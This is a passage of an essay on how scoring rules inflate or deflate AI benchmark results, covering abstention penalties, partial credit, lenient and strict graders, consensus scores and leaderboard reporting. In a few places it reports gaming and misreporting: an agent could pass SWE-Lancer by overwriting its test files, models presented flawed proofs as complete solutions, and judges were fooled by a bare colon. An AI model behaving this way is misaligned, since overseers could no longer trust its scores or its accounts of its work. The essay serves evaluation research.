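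By the end it abstained even on problems it had always solved. With penalties below the break-even level, it kept answering most of the problems it usually got wrong. So the model learned a general habit of answering or declining from the penalty, with little regard to its chances on a particular problem. The model has only 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may learn to discriminate better. But it was also hard to teach one model to adjust to different thresholds or penalties in two other training experiments that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reviews. Models trained with a threshold or penalty in the prompt responded to it weakly or not at all, while separate models trained for one penalty each did well when penalties were high.

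The objection to penalties in human tests therefore applies to models as a point about measurement, but not as a point about fairness. A penalty that disadvantages a timid student is unfair to the student, but nobody owes a model that kind of fairness. A customer who buys a model gets its tendency to guess along with its knowledge. Do Rosario and colleagues withheld their scoring rule because they wanted to measure how each product behaves as sold.

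A system's tendency to decline is hard to measure because a sentence in the prompt can change it. The researchers' prompts told the OpenAI and Gemini systems to decline when the documents didn't contain the answer. CustomGPT.ai's platform didn't accept this instruction, which the researchers discovered only afterwards. Its product still declined most often, but the other two systems' abstention rates partly reflect the prompt.

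### What open rubrics cost

Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which states the scoring rule so that a model that guesses too often can abstain more and one that abstains too often can guess more. Evaluators can also vary the penalty to see whether a model adjusts, which is a useful ability in itself. Examiners have always been able to tell students the scoring rule, but temperament still affected scores because cautious students left too many blanks. Open rubrics haven't fully removed the similar effect in models either, given how much their abstention depends on wording.

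The main drawback of an open rubric is that it is unrealistic, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People who ask a chatbot for a date or a dosage rarely tell it to answer only if it is more than 75% sure. An open rubric measures how a model performs when told the penalty, which can be much better than how it performs otherwise. In the SimpleQA experiment, stating the penalty raised all four models' scores, by 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 20 for Grok 4. Quoting Grok's 0.22 as a measure of its everyday reliability would be an inflated claim, because users who ask only the question get the behaviour that scored 0.02.

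Unlike an open rubric, an unstated rule could also test whether a model recognizes for itself that a wrong elevator limit is worse than a wrong acronym. To build such a test, an evaluator would have to set a penalty for each kind of error, which Kalai and colleagues concede is difficult.

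## Experiments and audits: partial credit and graders that accept too much

Penalties for wrong answers suit questions that a model gets either right or wrong. But an agent that writes a report or changes a program may do only part of the job well, so the evaluator has to decide how much credit to give. Many evaluators use a rubric, a list of requirements with points for each. They can report the same points as an average score, which gives partial credit, or as a pass rate, which depends on how many points a run needs to pass.

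*EverydayBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday digital work, shows how much the pass mark matters. A run normally passes if it earns at least 85% of the points and scores at least 3 on every part of the rubric. The paper also applies other pass marks to the same runs.

| Pass mark | Share of runs that pass |
|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% |
| 85% | 31.7% |
| 95% | 7.4% |

The choice of pass mark hardly affects how the agents rank. Rankings at pass marks from 75% to 90% have correlations of at least 0.94 with the ranking at 85%. A buyer could therefore use any of these pass marks to compare agents, but each would give a very different estimate of how often an agent does a satisfactory job. An agent's rank can also depend on whether agents are ranked by average score or pass rate. Qwen Code running GPT-6 Sol came seventeenth on average score but eighth on pass rate, presumably because it did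 very badly on the tasks it failed.

### Points for unfinished work

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) gives models 70 workplace questions about spreadsheets and checks the answers against 791 yes-or-no criteria. One question asks for the form codes that identify patients who have arthritis or haven't left home for over four weeks. One attempt met four of the seven criteria, or 57%, but left out some of the eight codes for housebound patients. Anyone who used that answer to find patients could miss some without knowing it. The benchmark counts the attempt as a failure because passing requires meeting every criterion. Gemini 4 Argon, the best of 20 model configurations, passed 38.3% of the time.

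*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about long documents and calculates both an average rubric score and a strict pass rate from the same answers. It ranks models by the strict rate, and the best model passed 30.7% of the items. It includes only questions that at least two leading models had got badly wrong. The spreadsheet tasks also come from work that models had failed at, so neither benchmark measures how often models fail at ordinary office questions.

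*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) shows where partial credit can come from. It asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper's rubric is a tree that splits the work into smaller and smaller requirements, ending in pass-or-fail criteria. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these criteria in total. The score at each branch is a weighted average of the scores below it. The weights reflect each requirement's importance, which may have little to do with its difficulty.

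Starace and colleagues report separate scores for the same submissions on three types of criteria: whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper.

| Who did the work | Overall score | Code looks correct | Code ran | Results matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, prompted to work in small steps | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
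| Human experts, best of three attempts on three papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Despite scoring 24.4%, o1 replicated none of the papers and matched none of their results. A reader could easily take the score to mean that it replicated about a quarter of the papers. The highest score in the paper-by-paper results was 68%, so the full-completion rate was zero for every model. Most of the points came from code that looked right but that the agents hadn't run successfully.

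Starace and colleagues deliberately gave credit for such code so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. That was reasonable in 2025, when a strict score would have been zero for everyone. But they also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only whether the code looks correct. The same o1 agent scores 43.4% on it. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between scores on the two versions, so anyone who quotes the 43.4% as a PaperBench score is inflating the result.

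The human experts scored 41.4% on the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1 averaged 26.6% over repeated runs on the same papers. Some of the experts' lead therefore comes from counting their best attempts instead of their average.

### What an empty answer earns

Partial credit can also reward an agent for doing nothing. In the spreadsheet benchmark, an empty answer meets 263 of the 791 criteria, or 33%. Some criteria only forbid an error, such as giving amounts in pounds instead of dollars. Others apply only if the answer mentions a certain item, and the grader counts them as met when the item is absent. An empty answer still scores zero on the strict pass rate, because every rubric has at least one criterion that requires the answer to state something.

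An evaluator can remove this bonus and still give partial credit. Artificial Analysis does this in its version of AutomationBench, a test of office workflows across several apps. It separates objectives, which the agent has to achieve, from guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. The score is the percentage of objectives achieved, or zero if the agent broke any guardrail, even if it achieved nine objectives out of ten. An idle agent breaks no guardrails but achieves no objectives, so it also gets zero.

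*FinReportBench* (2026), a test of writing financial reports, uses a more gradual method. Its rubric has four basic checks, such as whether the file is readable, and failing any required one makes the total zero. Four identity items test whether the document is recognizably a professional research report, and 27 items cover details. A partly satisfied item earns half a point, and the benchmark scales down the credit for details according to the identity score. Suppose all items have equal weight, and a report earns 2 of the 4 identity points and 20 of the 27 detail points. Simple addition would give 22/31, or 71%, but the benchmark gives (2 + 0.5 × 20)/31, or 39%.

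OpenAI's HealthBench tests answers to health questions in 5,000 conversations and can deduct points. Doctors wrote criteria worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is its total divided by the positive points available. If 50 positive points are available, an answer that earns 40 but loses 10 for harmful advice scores 60%, the same as a harmless answer that earns 30. The average score doesn't distinguish between these answers, though the difference matters to patients.

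Because of the negative points, an answer can score below zero, and researchers handle this differently. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) follows the official method, which averages all the scores and then replaces the average with zero if it is negative. The scoring code in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each negative score to zero before averaging. If one answer scores 60% and another −20%, the official average is 20% and the alternative is 30%. The second method is more lenient because a very harmful answer lowers the average no more than a useless one.

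Long answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria, and Artificial Analysis adjusts its HealthBench scores for length.

### Final answers and proofs

Mathematics contests also differ in how much of the work they mark. On the AIME, the grader checks only the final answer. At the USA Mathematical Olympiad and the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants write proofs for six problems, and each proof earns up to seven points. A useful first step might earn one or two points, and a small gap might lose one. A score of 35 out of 42 could come from five perfect proofs and a blank, or from six proofs each with small flaws.

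Marking only the final answer is lenient about reasoning, because a model can get full marks by noticing a pattern in a few small cases and assuming that it continues. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest and had human experts mark the proofs. Every model in the first round averaged less than 5% of the marks, although some did well on the AIME, which is marked on final answers alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added later, got about 25%. The models generally presented their flawed proofs as complete solutions.

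Olympiad problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the marking rule doesn't explain the whole gap. AI systems soon became much better at proofs. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 out of 42 at the International Olympiad. A year later, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). A perfect score is the same whether or not graders give partial credit, because every proof is complete.

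### Sudden jumps under strict scoring

All-or-nothing scoring can also mislead, by making steady progress look like a sudden leap. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. If such jumps are real and unpredictable, a developer could train a larger model without knowing what it will be able to do.

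Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose the right answer to a question is 20 tokens long, and a model gets each token right independently with probability p. It gets the whole answer right with probability p^20. Now suppose each new model makes half as many token errors as the last.

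| Model | Tokens right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 2 | 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 3 | 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 6 | 98.75% | 0.25 | 78% |

The number of wrong tokens halves from each model to the next, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for two models and then climbs quickly. Model 1 would average one fully correct answer in about 27,000 questions, so on a test of 100 questions it would look as if it had no ability at all.

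Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on real models. OpenAI's GPT-3 models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when the researchers required an exact answer, but progress looked smooth when they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct the answer. With a larger test, even the small models did better than chance under the exact-answer rule. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, the researchers found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing metrics. They also produced similar jumps in image models by choosing a strict metric.

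One reply is that the strict score measures what users need. A customer who wants the product of two numbers can't use an answer with one wrong digit. In the table, usable answers rise from almost none to a majority, even though the token errors fall smoothly.

Wei and colleagues had already recognized that exact matching could disguise gradual improvement, but they pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice accuracy also has a threshold, because a model gets no credit until the right option becomes its most probable one. When they used the Brier score, which gives credit for the probability a model puts on the right option, the jumps disappeared on the tasks they examined.

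Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that, even under smooth metrics, performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then rose. This doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who said they weren't ruling out real emergent abilities.

Partial credit is therefore often better for forecasting. Someone who knew the token error rates of the first three models in the table could predict that the fourth would get 36% of answers right, which would be hard to predict from their strict scores of 0%, 1% and 12%. Real forecasts are less exact, because token errors aren't independent and one early mistake can spoil the rest of an answer. But partial credit is still a poor description of what a current model can do, since Model 3 gets 90% of tokens right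 but only 12% of answers.

### Tests and judges that accept too much

Even a strict pass rate is too high if the grader misses mistakes. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) introduced a testing tool called EvalPlus in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* They raised the average number of tests per problem from fewer than 10 to more than 700 for the 164 programming problems that OpenAI had used to test Codex. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88% to 76%. Across 26 models, the largest relative drops were between 19% and 29%, depending on how many attempts the models had.

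Weak tests inflate scores more when a model gets many attempts. Suppose every program a model writes for a problem is wrong, but 2% of them pass the tests. Its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, but its pass@100 is 87%.

Agent benchmarks have had cruder faults. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks in *τ-bench*. In some of those tasks the customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, so the database should end up unchanged. An agent that never replied therefore passed these tasks, just like one that correctly refused. They also found that on SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and pass everything without doing any of the work.

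Language models that act as judges can be lenient in less predictable ways. Petrov and colleagues had two models grade the Olympiad proofs that human experts had also graded, and the models inflated the scores by a factor of up to 20. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges sometimes accepted a response that was only a colon or a stock opening such as "Thought process:", even when they had a reference answer. Newer judges may be better, but evaluators can find such errors only by rechecking answers that passed.

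Starace and colleagues tested PaperBench's judge more thoroughly by comparing its verdicts with human marks on five partial replications. They report F1 scores, which are lowered by both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected work; a perfect score is 1. The judge scored 0.83 overall and 0.94 on whether results matched. It scored lowest, 0.72, on whether code looked correct, which is where the agents earned most of their points. An F1 score doesn't show whether a judge is too generous or too harsh, so the agents' true scores could be higher or lower than reported.

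### Tests and answer keys that reject correct work

Graders can also reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was for a time the standard test of AI programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the problems (59.4%).

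The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accept only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a programmer who fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't mention. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

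The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, all of which o3 had trouble with. Still, the 82 flawed problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models did solve them, apparently from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these require a particular parameter name, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. A model that has seen the solution can therefore pass tests that are too strict for a programmer who has only the description.

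SWE-bench's tests have also been too lenient. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to two versions of the benchmark and found 345 wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted. Correcting these grading errors changed the rankings on both leaderboards. So a SWE-bench score could be too high or too low, and making the tests stricter would have corrected only the errors that inflated it.

Even multiple-choice tests can mark correct answers wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, who gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and the official key disagreed. The researchers resolved 63 of these cases and found the key wrong in all of them and the models' answer right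 in 61.

One of the questions asks what happens to net exports and GDP when an American buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. In the answer key, both fall. But the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports, so GDP stays the same, as the models answered.

Correcting those 61 questions would raise each of the 12 models' scores by 1.1 percentage points and leave their order unchanged. Checking only the questions where all 12 models disagree with the key also misses errors. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys among the same questions, and all 12 models had disagreed with the original key on only 34 of them. Together the two efforts found 114 wrong keys, so a model that answered every question correctly would score about 98% under the original key. An error of that size hardly matters for a model that scores 60%, but it could account for much of the gap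 between the best models and a perfect score.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

FrontierCode, a programming benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is designed to prevent both kinds of error. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked with the maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes to accept. The maintainers set tasks from their own projects and wrote the marking criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The standard is whether they would accept the agent's change.

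Some criteria are blockers, which check for faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change, such as bugs, damage to existing features and edits to unrelated files. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. A solution that meets every blocker passes, and its score is the weighted share of the whole rubric that it meets, including criteria such as style and readability.

With this order of steps, partial credit makes the score stricter. Cognition reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% on the largest version of the original benchmark. Failed solutions earned nothing, so its passing solutions earned about 93% of the available points on average. In PaperBench, by contrast, most of the credit went to work that was far from complete.

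Lu and colleagues also looked for graders that were too lenient or too strict. Each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and wrote a valid solution that differed from the official one to see whether it would fail. A language model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, so that they don't reject good code over a name, as SWE-bench did with "get_annotation". The agent's own tests must fail on the unfixed code, which shows that they detect the problem. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-bench Pro, a rival benchmark.

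Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) covers more projects, sets larger tasks and has 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Because the tasks changed along with the criteria, the stricter standard may explain only part of these drops. A score can't exceed the pass rate, so Claude Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts on version 2.0. Cognition makes one lenient choice by showing each model at its highest-scoring reasoning setting.

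A maintainer's judgement is still partly a matter of taste. One task in the original benchmark requires a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output is identical, but the solution fails a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Some maintainers would probably have merged the solution and fixed it themselves. The score is good evidence of whether these maintainers would accept a change, but it is too strict for a reader who only wants to know whether the code works.

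FrontierCode 2.0 also puts more weight on "thoroughness", which means meeting requirements that the prompt doesn't state. This resembles the problem that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The difference is whether a careful programmer could have worked out the requirement. If a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, an agent can find it by reading the code. In the SWE-bench case, an agent couldn't have learned from the description that the tests covered two other faults.

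## How developers and leaderboards report scores

Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed give a model essentially no credit for admitting that it doesn't know. In June 2025, the researchers took eight of the benchmarks from two general leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, from their own leaderboards.

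MMLU-Pro and GPQA (a test of graduate-level science) are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option. On SWE-bench, an agent that reports it couldn't fix a bug gets the same zero as one that submits broken code. On Humanity's Last Exam, models state how confident they are, and the published results include a measure of calibration, but the main ranking uses accuracy.

The partial exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way should get 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with some factual errors or made-up details should get 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues inferred from these grading instructions, not from actual grades, that "I don't know" earns some credit, but probably less than a passable answer with made-up details.

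Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence. HELM as a whole has hundreds of tests, and some of them accept "I don't know". But developers quote the popular ones. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The survey also covered only how benchmarks treat uncertainty, so it can't show how common the other two kinds of leniency are.

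### The rules of one current leaderboard

Artificial Analysis publishes unusually detailed rules for its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations into one score. These are the rules as of November 2026:

| Evaluation | Share of index | Attempts per task | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (business projects) | 15% | 1 | Meeting a rubric and beating other models' work |
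| FrontierCode 2.0 (software changes) | 15% | 3 | Weighted rubric, or zero if any blocker fails |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 3 | Passing every test |
| AA-Omniscience (factual questions) | 15% | 1 | Accuracy (10%) and a low hallucination rate (5%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 10% | 3 | Passing every test |
| CritPt, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 5 | Right answer |
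| HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | 10% | 1 | Right answer |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 5% | 1 | Share of objectives met, or zero if any guardrail breaks |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 5 | Meeting every criterion |

None of the nine counts only the best of several attempts. When a model tries a task three or five times, Artificial Analysis averages the results. It is also mostly strict about unfinished work.

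The index still looks much like the benchmarks of 2025, though, by the test that Kalai and colleagues applied. Only one component, the hallucination rate, is designed to distinguish a wrong answer from an honest blank, and it counts for 5% of the index. Models state their confidence in each HLE-Diamond answer, as the official prompt instructs, but that confidence does not affect their score.

The denominators are mostly strict too. On GDP.pdf, every model's score is out of 500 attempts, and errors and missing attempts count as failures. On HLE-Diamond, a model that can't process images is still scored out of all 1,000 questions, including 272 that come with a picture. If such a model got 60% of the text-only questions right and none of the others, it would score 44%. That score is reasonable for a claim about academic questions in general, but too low for a claim about text-only questions.

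CritPt shows how the choice of tasks affects a score. The full test has 70 problems, but the index uses only 40, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. A model that always solves those 30 and half of the other 40 would score 71% on the full test and 50% on the subset. Dropping easy problems helps separate the best models, but the 50% understates the model's performance on the full test.

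The rules for reading answers are more forgiving. For multiple-choice tests, Artificial Analysis asks the model to end with a line such as "Answer: B". If the model doesn't, the software searches for other patterns, such as "answer is B" or a single letter at the end. It takes the last match, so a model that corrects itself gets credit for the correction. This seems right for a test of knowledge, though a program that needed the answer in a fixed format might not accept these variations.

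The published pattern matches a single letter after "Answer:", so the software would apparently count "Answer: I don't know" as a choice of option I. MMLU-Pro has options A to J, so a model that abstained this way could earn a point by luck. Outsiders could spot this flaw only because Artificial Analysis published the pattern. The effect was probably tiny, since models rarely abstain on multiple-choice tests, and the company dropped MMLU-Pro from the index in January 2026.

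For open-ended questions, a language model judges whether an answer matches the official one. On Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond, the judge's instructions are to accept numerical answers within a small margin of error but reject anything ambiguous.

Two organizations can also get different scores from the same tasks. Artificial Analysis and Surge AI both run the 100 tasks in GDP.pdf, which Surge AI created, but they feed the documents to the models differently and use different judges. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

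### Three scores for o1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports three scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam with whole-number answers.

| How the system chose its answer | Average score out of 15 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| One sample per problem | 11.1 | 74% |
| Most common answer among 64 samples | 12.5 | 83% |
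| Top answer among 1,000 samples, as ranked by a learned scoring function | 13.9 | 93% |

All three methods end with a single answer and none uses the answer key, so the 93% is a best-of-n score, not a pass@1,000 score. OpenAI could have achieved it in the exam, given enough computing power.

In its opening paragraph, OpenAI wrote that o1 places among the top 500 students in the United States on this exam. That ranking rests on the score of 13.9 (93%), which took 1,000 samples, but OpenAI doesn't mention the samples until the mathematics results. It gave no student ranking for the 11.1 (74%) that o1 averaged with one sample. The 93% overstates how well o1 does when someone asks it once by 19 percentage points.

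The public couldn't use that version of o1 yet. OpenAI released an earlier version, o1-preview, which scored 44.6% with one sample and 56.7% with a consensus of 64 samples. ChatGPT users who had read about the top 500 students got a model that solved fewer than half the problems on a single attempt.

Consensus made much less difference on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. It raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0% but lowered its score on the biology questions from 69.2% to 68.4%. o1-preview gained 5 points from consensus, which turned o1's 4-point lead into a tie. A reader comparing the two models would therefore need to know which rule produced the scores.

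The same announcement reports a more extreme case from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. A version of o1 with extra training scored 213 points under the contest's rules, which allow 50 submissions per problem, and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The contest's own grader selected the best submissions, much as the answer key does in pass@k. OpenAI put the number of submissions beside the score, so a careful reader would not mistake the result for a gold medal, though a headline writer easily could.

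### The Grok 3 charts

Five months later, xAI announced its Grok 3 model with a score of 93.3% on the 2025 AIME. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) includes the label "cons@64" beside the number in the text. The model scored 77.3% with a single attempt, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025), so consensus added 16 points.

People argued about how xAI compared Grok 3 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Inside Telecom's *xAI's Grok 3 Sparks Debate Over AI Benchmarks* explains that xAI's chart showed Grok 3's consensus score next to o3-mini-high's scores but left out o3-mini-high's consensus score. An OpenAI employee objected publicly, and Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied, "We just used the same method you guys used" (LatestLY, *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading*).

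Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had also published consensus scores in its charts, and OpenAI had based its best-known claim about o1 on an even more generous method. But OpenAI's appendix to the o1 announcement lists both single-attempt and consensus scores on the AIME for all three models it compares. If one model in a chart gets 64 attempts and another gets one, the chart can't show which model is better. Consensus scoring had raised o1's score by 9 points on the previous year's exam, and a gain of that size for o3-mini-high could have changed the comparison.

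xAI's text does not clearly state the scoring rule for some of its other numbers. Right after the 93.3%, xAI reported that Grok 3 scored 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on a programming test, but did not make clear whether "cons@64" applied to those scores too. The sentence reporting Grok 3 mini's 95.8% on the 2024 AIME has no label.

The dispute shows that at least a few specialists noticed the difference in rules, but not how most people understood the chart. Perhaps many readers took 93.3% to be Grok 3's score on a single attempt, and perhaps most of them just concluded that it was good at mathematics, which was true. Finding out would require showing people the chart and asking what they think it means, because a company's announcement only shows what the company disclosed.

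### Tools, teams of agents and rivals' scores

Later announcements often report scores for different system setups as well as different numbers of attempts. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, the model scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, as Scientific American reported. With tools it scored 38.6%, and Grok 4 Heavy, which has several agents work on the same question, scored 44.4%. Each figure fairly describes a particular product, but "Grok 4 scored 44%" would poorly describe the model most people were using.

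Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 labels the model's 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam as a score with tools. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, the refined version of that exam, without tools. The two results therefore differ both in the questions asked and in whether tools were allowed.

When a table compares several companies' models, the source of the rivals' scores also matters. *The table was honest* (Onyx Digital Intelligence, 2026) examines xAI's launch table for Grok 4.6, which compares four models on ten benchmarks. According to its footnote, the scores for other companies' models are "the best of self-reported or publicly available results". This rule is lenient towards xAI's rivals, and they had the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks. The author had expected a marketing exercise but concluded that the table was honest.

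I would still be careful with such a table.

A rival's highest published score may come from a run with more attempts, better tools or a more generous grader than xAI used for its own model, and the footnote doesn't identify which scores did. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and publishes the average with a margin of one standard error. When its results differ from other published scores, it often can't trace the cause, because whoever ran the other test didn't report the prompt or the temperature.

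### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also test many versions of a model, without giving any of them a second attempt, and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. It found that a handful of companies could test several versions privately before a release and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

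When a company tests several versions of a model and reports the highest rating, part of the winner's lead is luck. Suppose it tests 27 equally good versions, and each version's rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, compared with about 6 points if the company tests only two versions. A footnote about attempts per question wouldn't reveal this, because each version may have followed the ordinary rules.

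New votes on the released model would gradually remove the effect of luck on its score, if the leaderboard didn't mix them with the old ones. But private testing also lets a company find out what voters like and release the version that has the most of it, and new votes wouldn't remove that advantage. That version really is better at winning votes, though it may not be better at anything else.

Testing before a release is not suspicious in itself. xAI disclosed that an early version of Grok 3 had topped the same leaderboard under the codename "chocolate". But readers also need to know how many other versions the company tried, and companies seldom have a reason to volunteer that.

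### 372 problems out of about 4,000

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems in total, mostly with a single prompt for each.

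The 372 is good evidence of what the model can do. A new proof is valuable even if the model failed on ten other problems first, and mathematicians can check it without knowing about those failures. If anything, the number underestimates what the model can do, because it might solve some of the remaining problems with more attempts.

A result of 372 out of 4,000 is a success rate of about 9%. This is the figure that matters to a mathematician who wants to know whether the model is likely to help with a particular problem, provided the problem resembles those on OpenAI's list. Adding another 4,000 problems that were far too hard would have halved the rate with no change in the model. The 9% is also not quite a pass@1 score, because some problems got more than one prompt, and a system can work through many approaches at length after a single prompt before it submits anything.

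The total of 372 problems also counts partial progress the same as a solution. If 40% of the problems had only partial results, for example, the model would have solved about 223, or 5.6% of those it tried. Mathematicians often publish partial results, but "AI solved 372 open problems" would be an inflated claim. "AI wrote 722 papers' worth of solutions" would be worse, since there are nearly two manuscripts for each problem.

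About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project. The check shows whether the argument proves the theorem as stated, but someone still has to read the statement to determine whether the theorem covers the whole original problem or only a special case.

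## Which scoring rule suits which claim

OpenAI's figures of 372 problems and a 9% success rate measure different aspects of the same mathematics results. People who want to reform benchmark scoring usually have one such aspect in mind and recommend the rule that measures it, so their proposals conflict less than they seem to.

### Four proposals

Kalai and colleagues want ordinary benchmarks to state a penalty for wrong answers inside the question, rather than leaving this to specialised hallucination tests, which rarely appear on leaderboards. An evaluator would only have to add a sentence to each existing question. Evaluators could still measure plain accuracy by setting the penalty to zero and instructing the model to make its best guess.

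Penalties for wrong answers make sense for coding tasks as well as factual questions. Suppose one coding agent submits 60 good patches and 40 bad ones, while another submits 55 good and 5 bad and reports that it couldn't fix the other 40 bugs. SWE-bench would rank the first agent higher, 60 to 55. But if rejecting a bad patch wastes half as much time as a good patch saves, the second agent is worth 52.5 good patches and the first only 40.

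The zero-penalty sentence may be the most useful part of the proposal. When the prompt included an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy, so the sentence makes accuracy a fairer comparison of knowledge, and adding it takes almost no effort. The evidence for stated penalties above zero is more mixed, since small differences in wording can change how often a model abstains, and some models hardly respond to penalties. A benchmark that adopts such penalties should also publish the score without the added sentence, because most people ask questions that way.

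Kelly and colleagues want evaluators to report both the "reliability floor", meaning success on every attempt, and the "ceiling", meaning success on at least one. (The reliability floor is unrelated to the floor score.) Their own exam supports this, because the floors separated the models and the ceilings barely did. The pattern could reverse on a very hard benchmark, with every floor near zero and only the ceilings differing between models, which is a good reason to publish both.

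"Floor" is a slightly misleading name, though, because the score keeps falling as the number of attempts (k) grows. A floor reported without k therefore means very little. For example, a model that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a pass^4 of 96% and a pass^100 of 37%.

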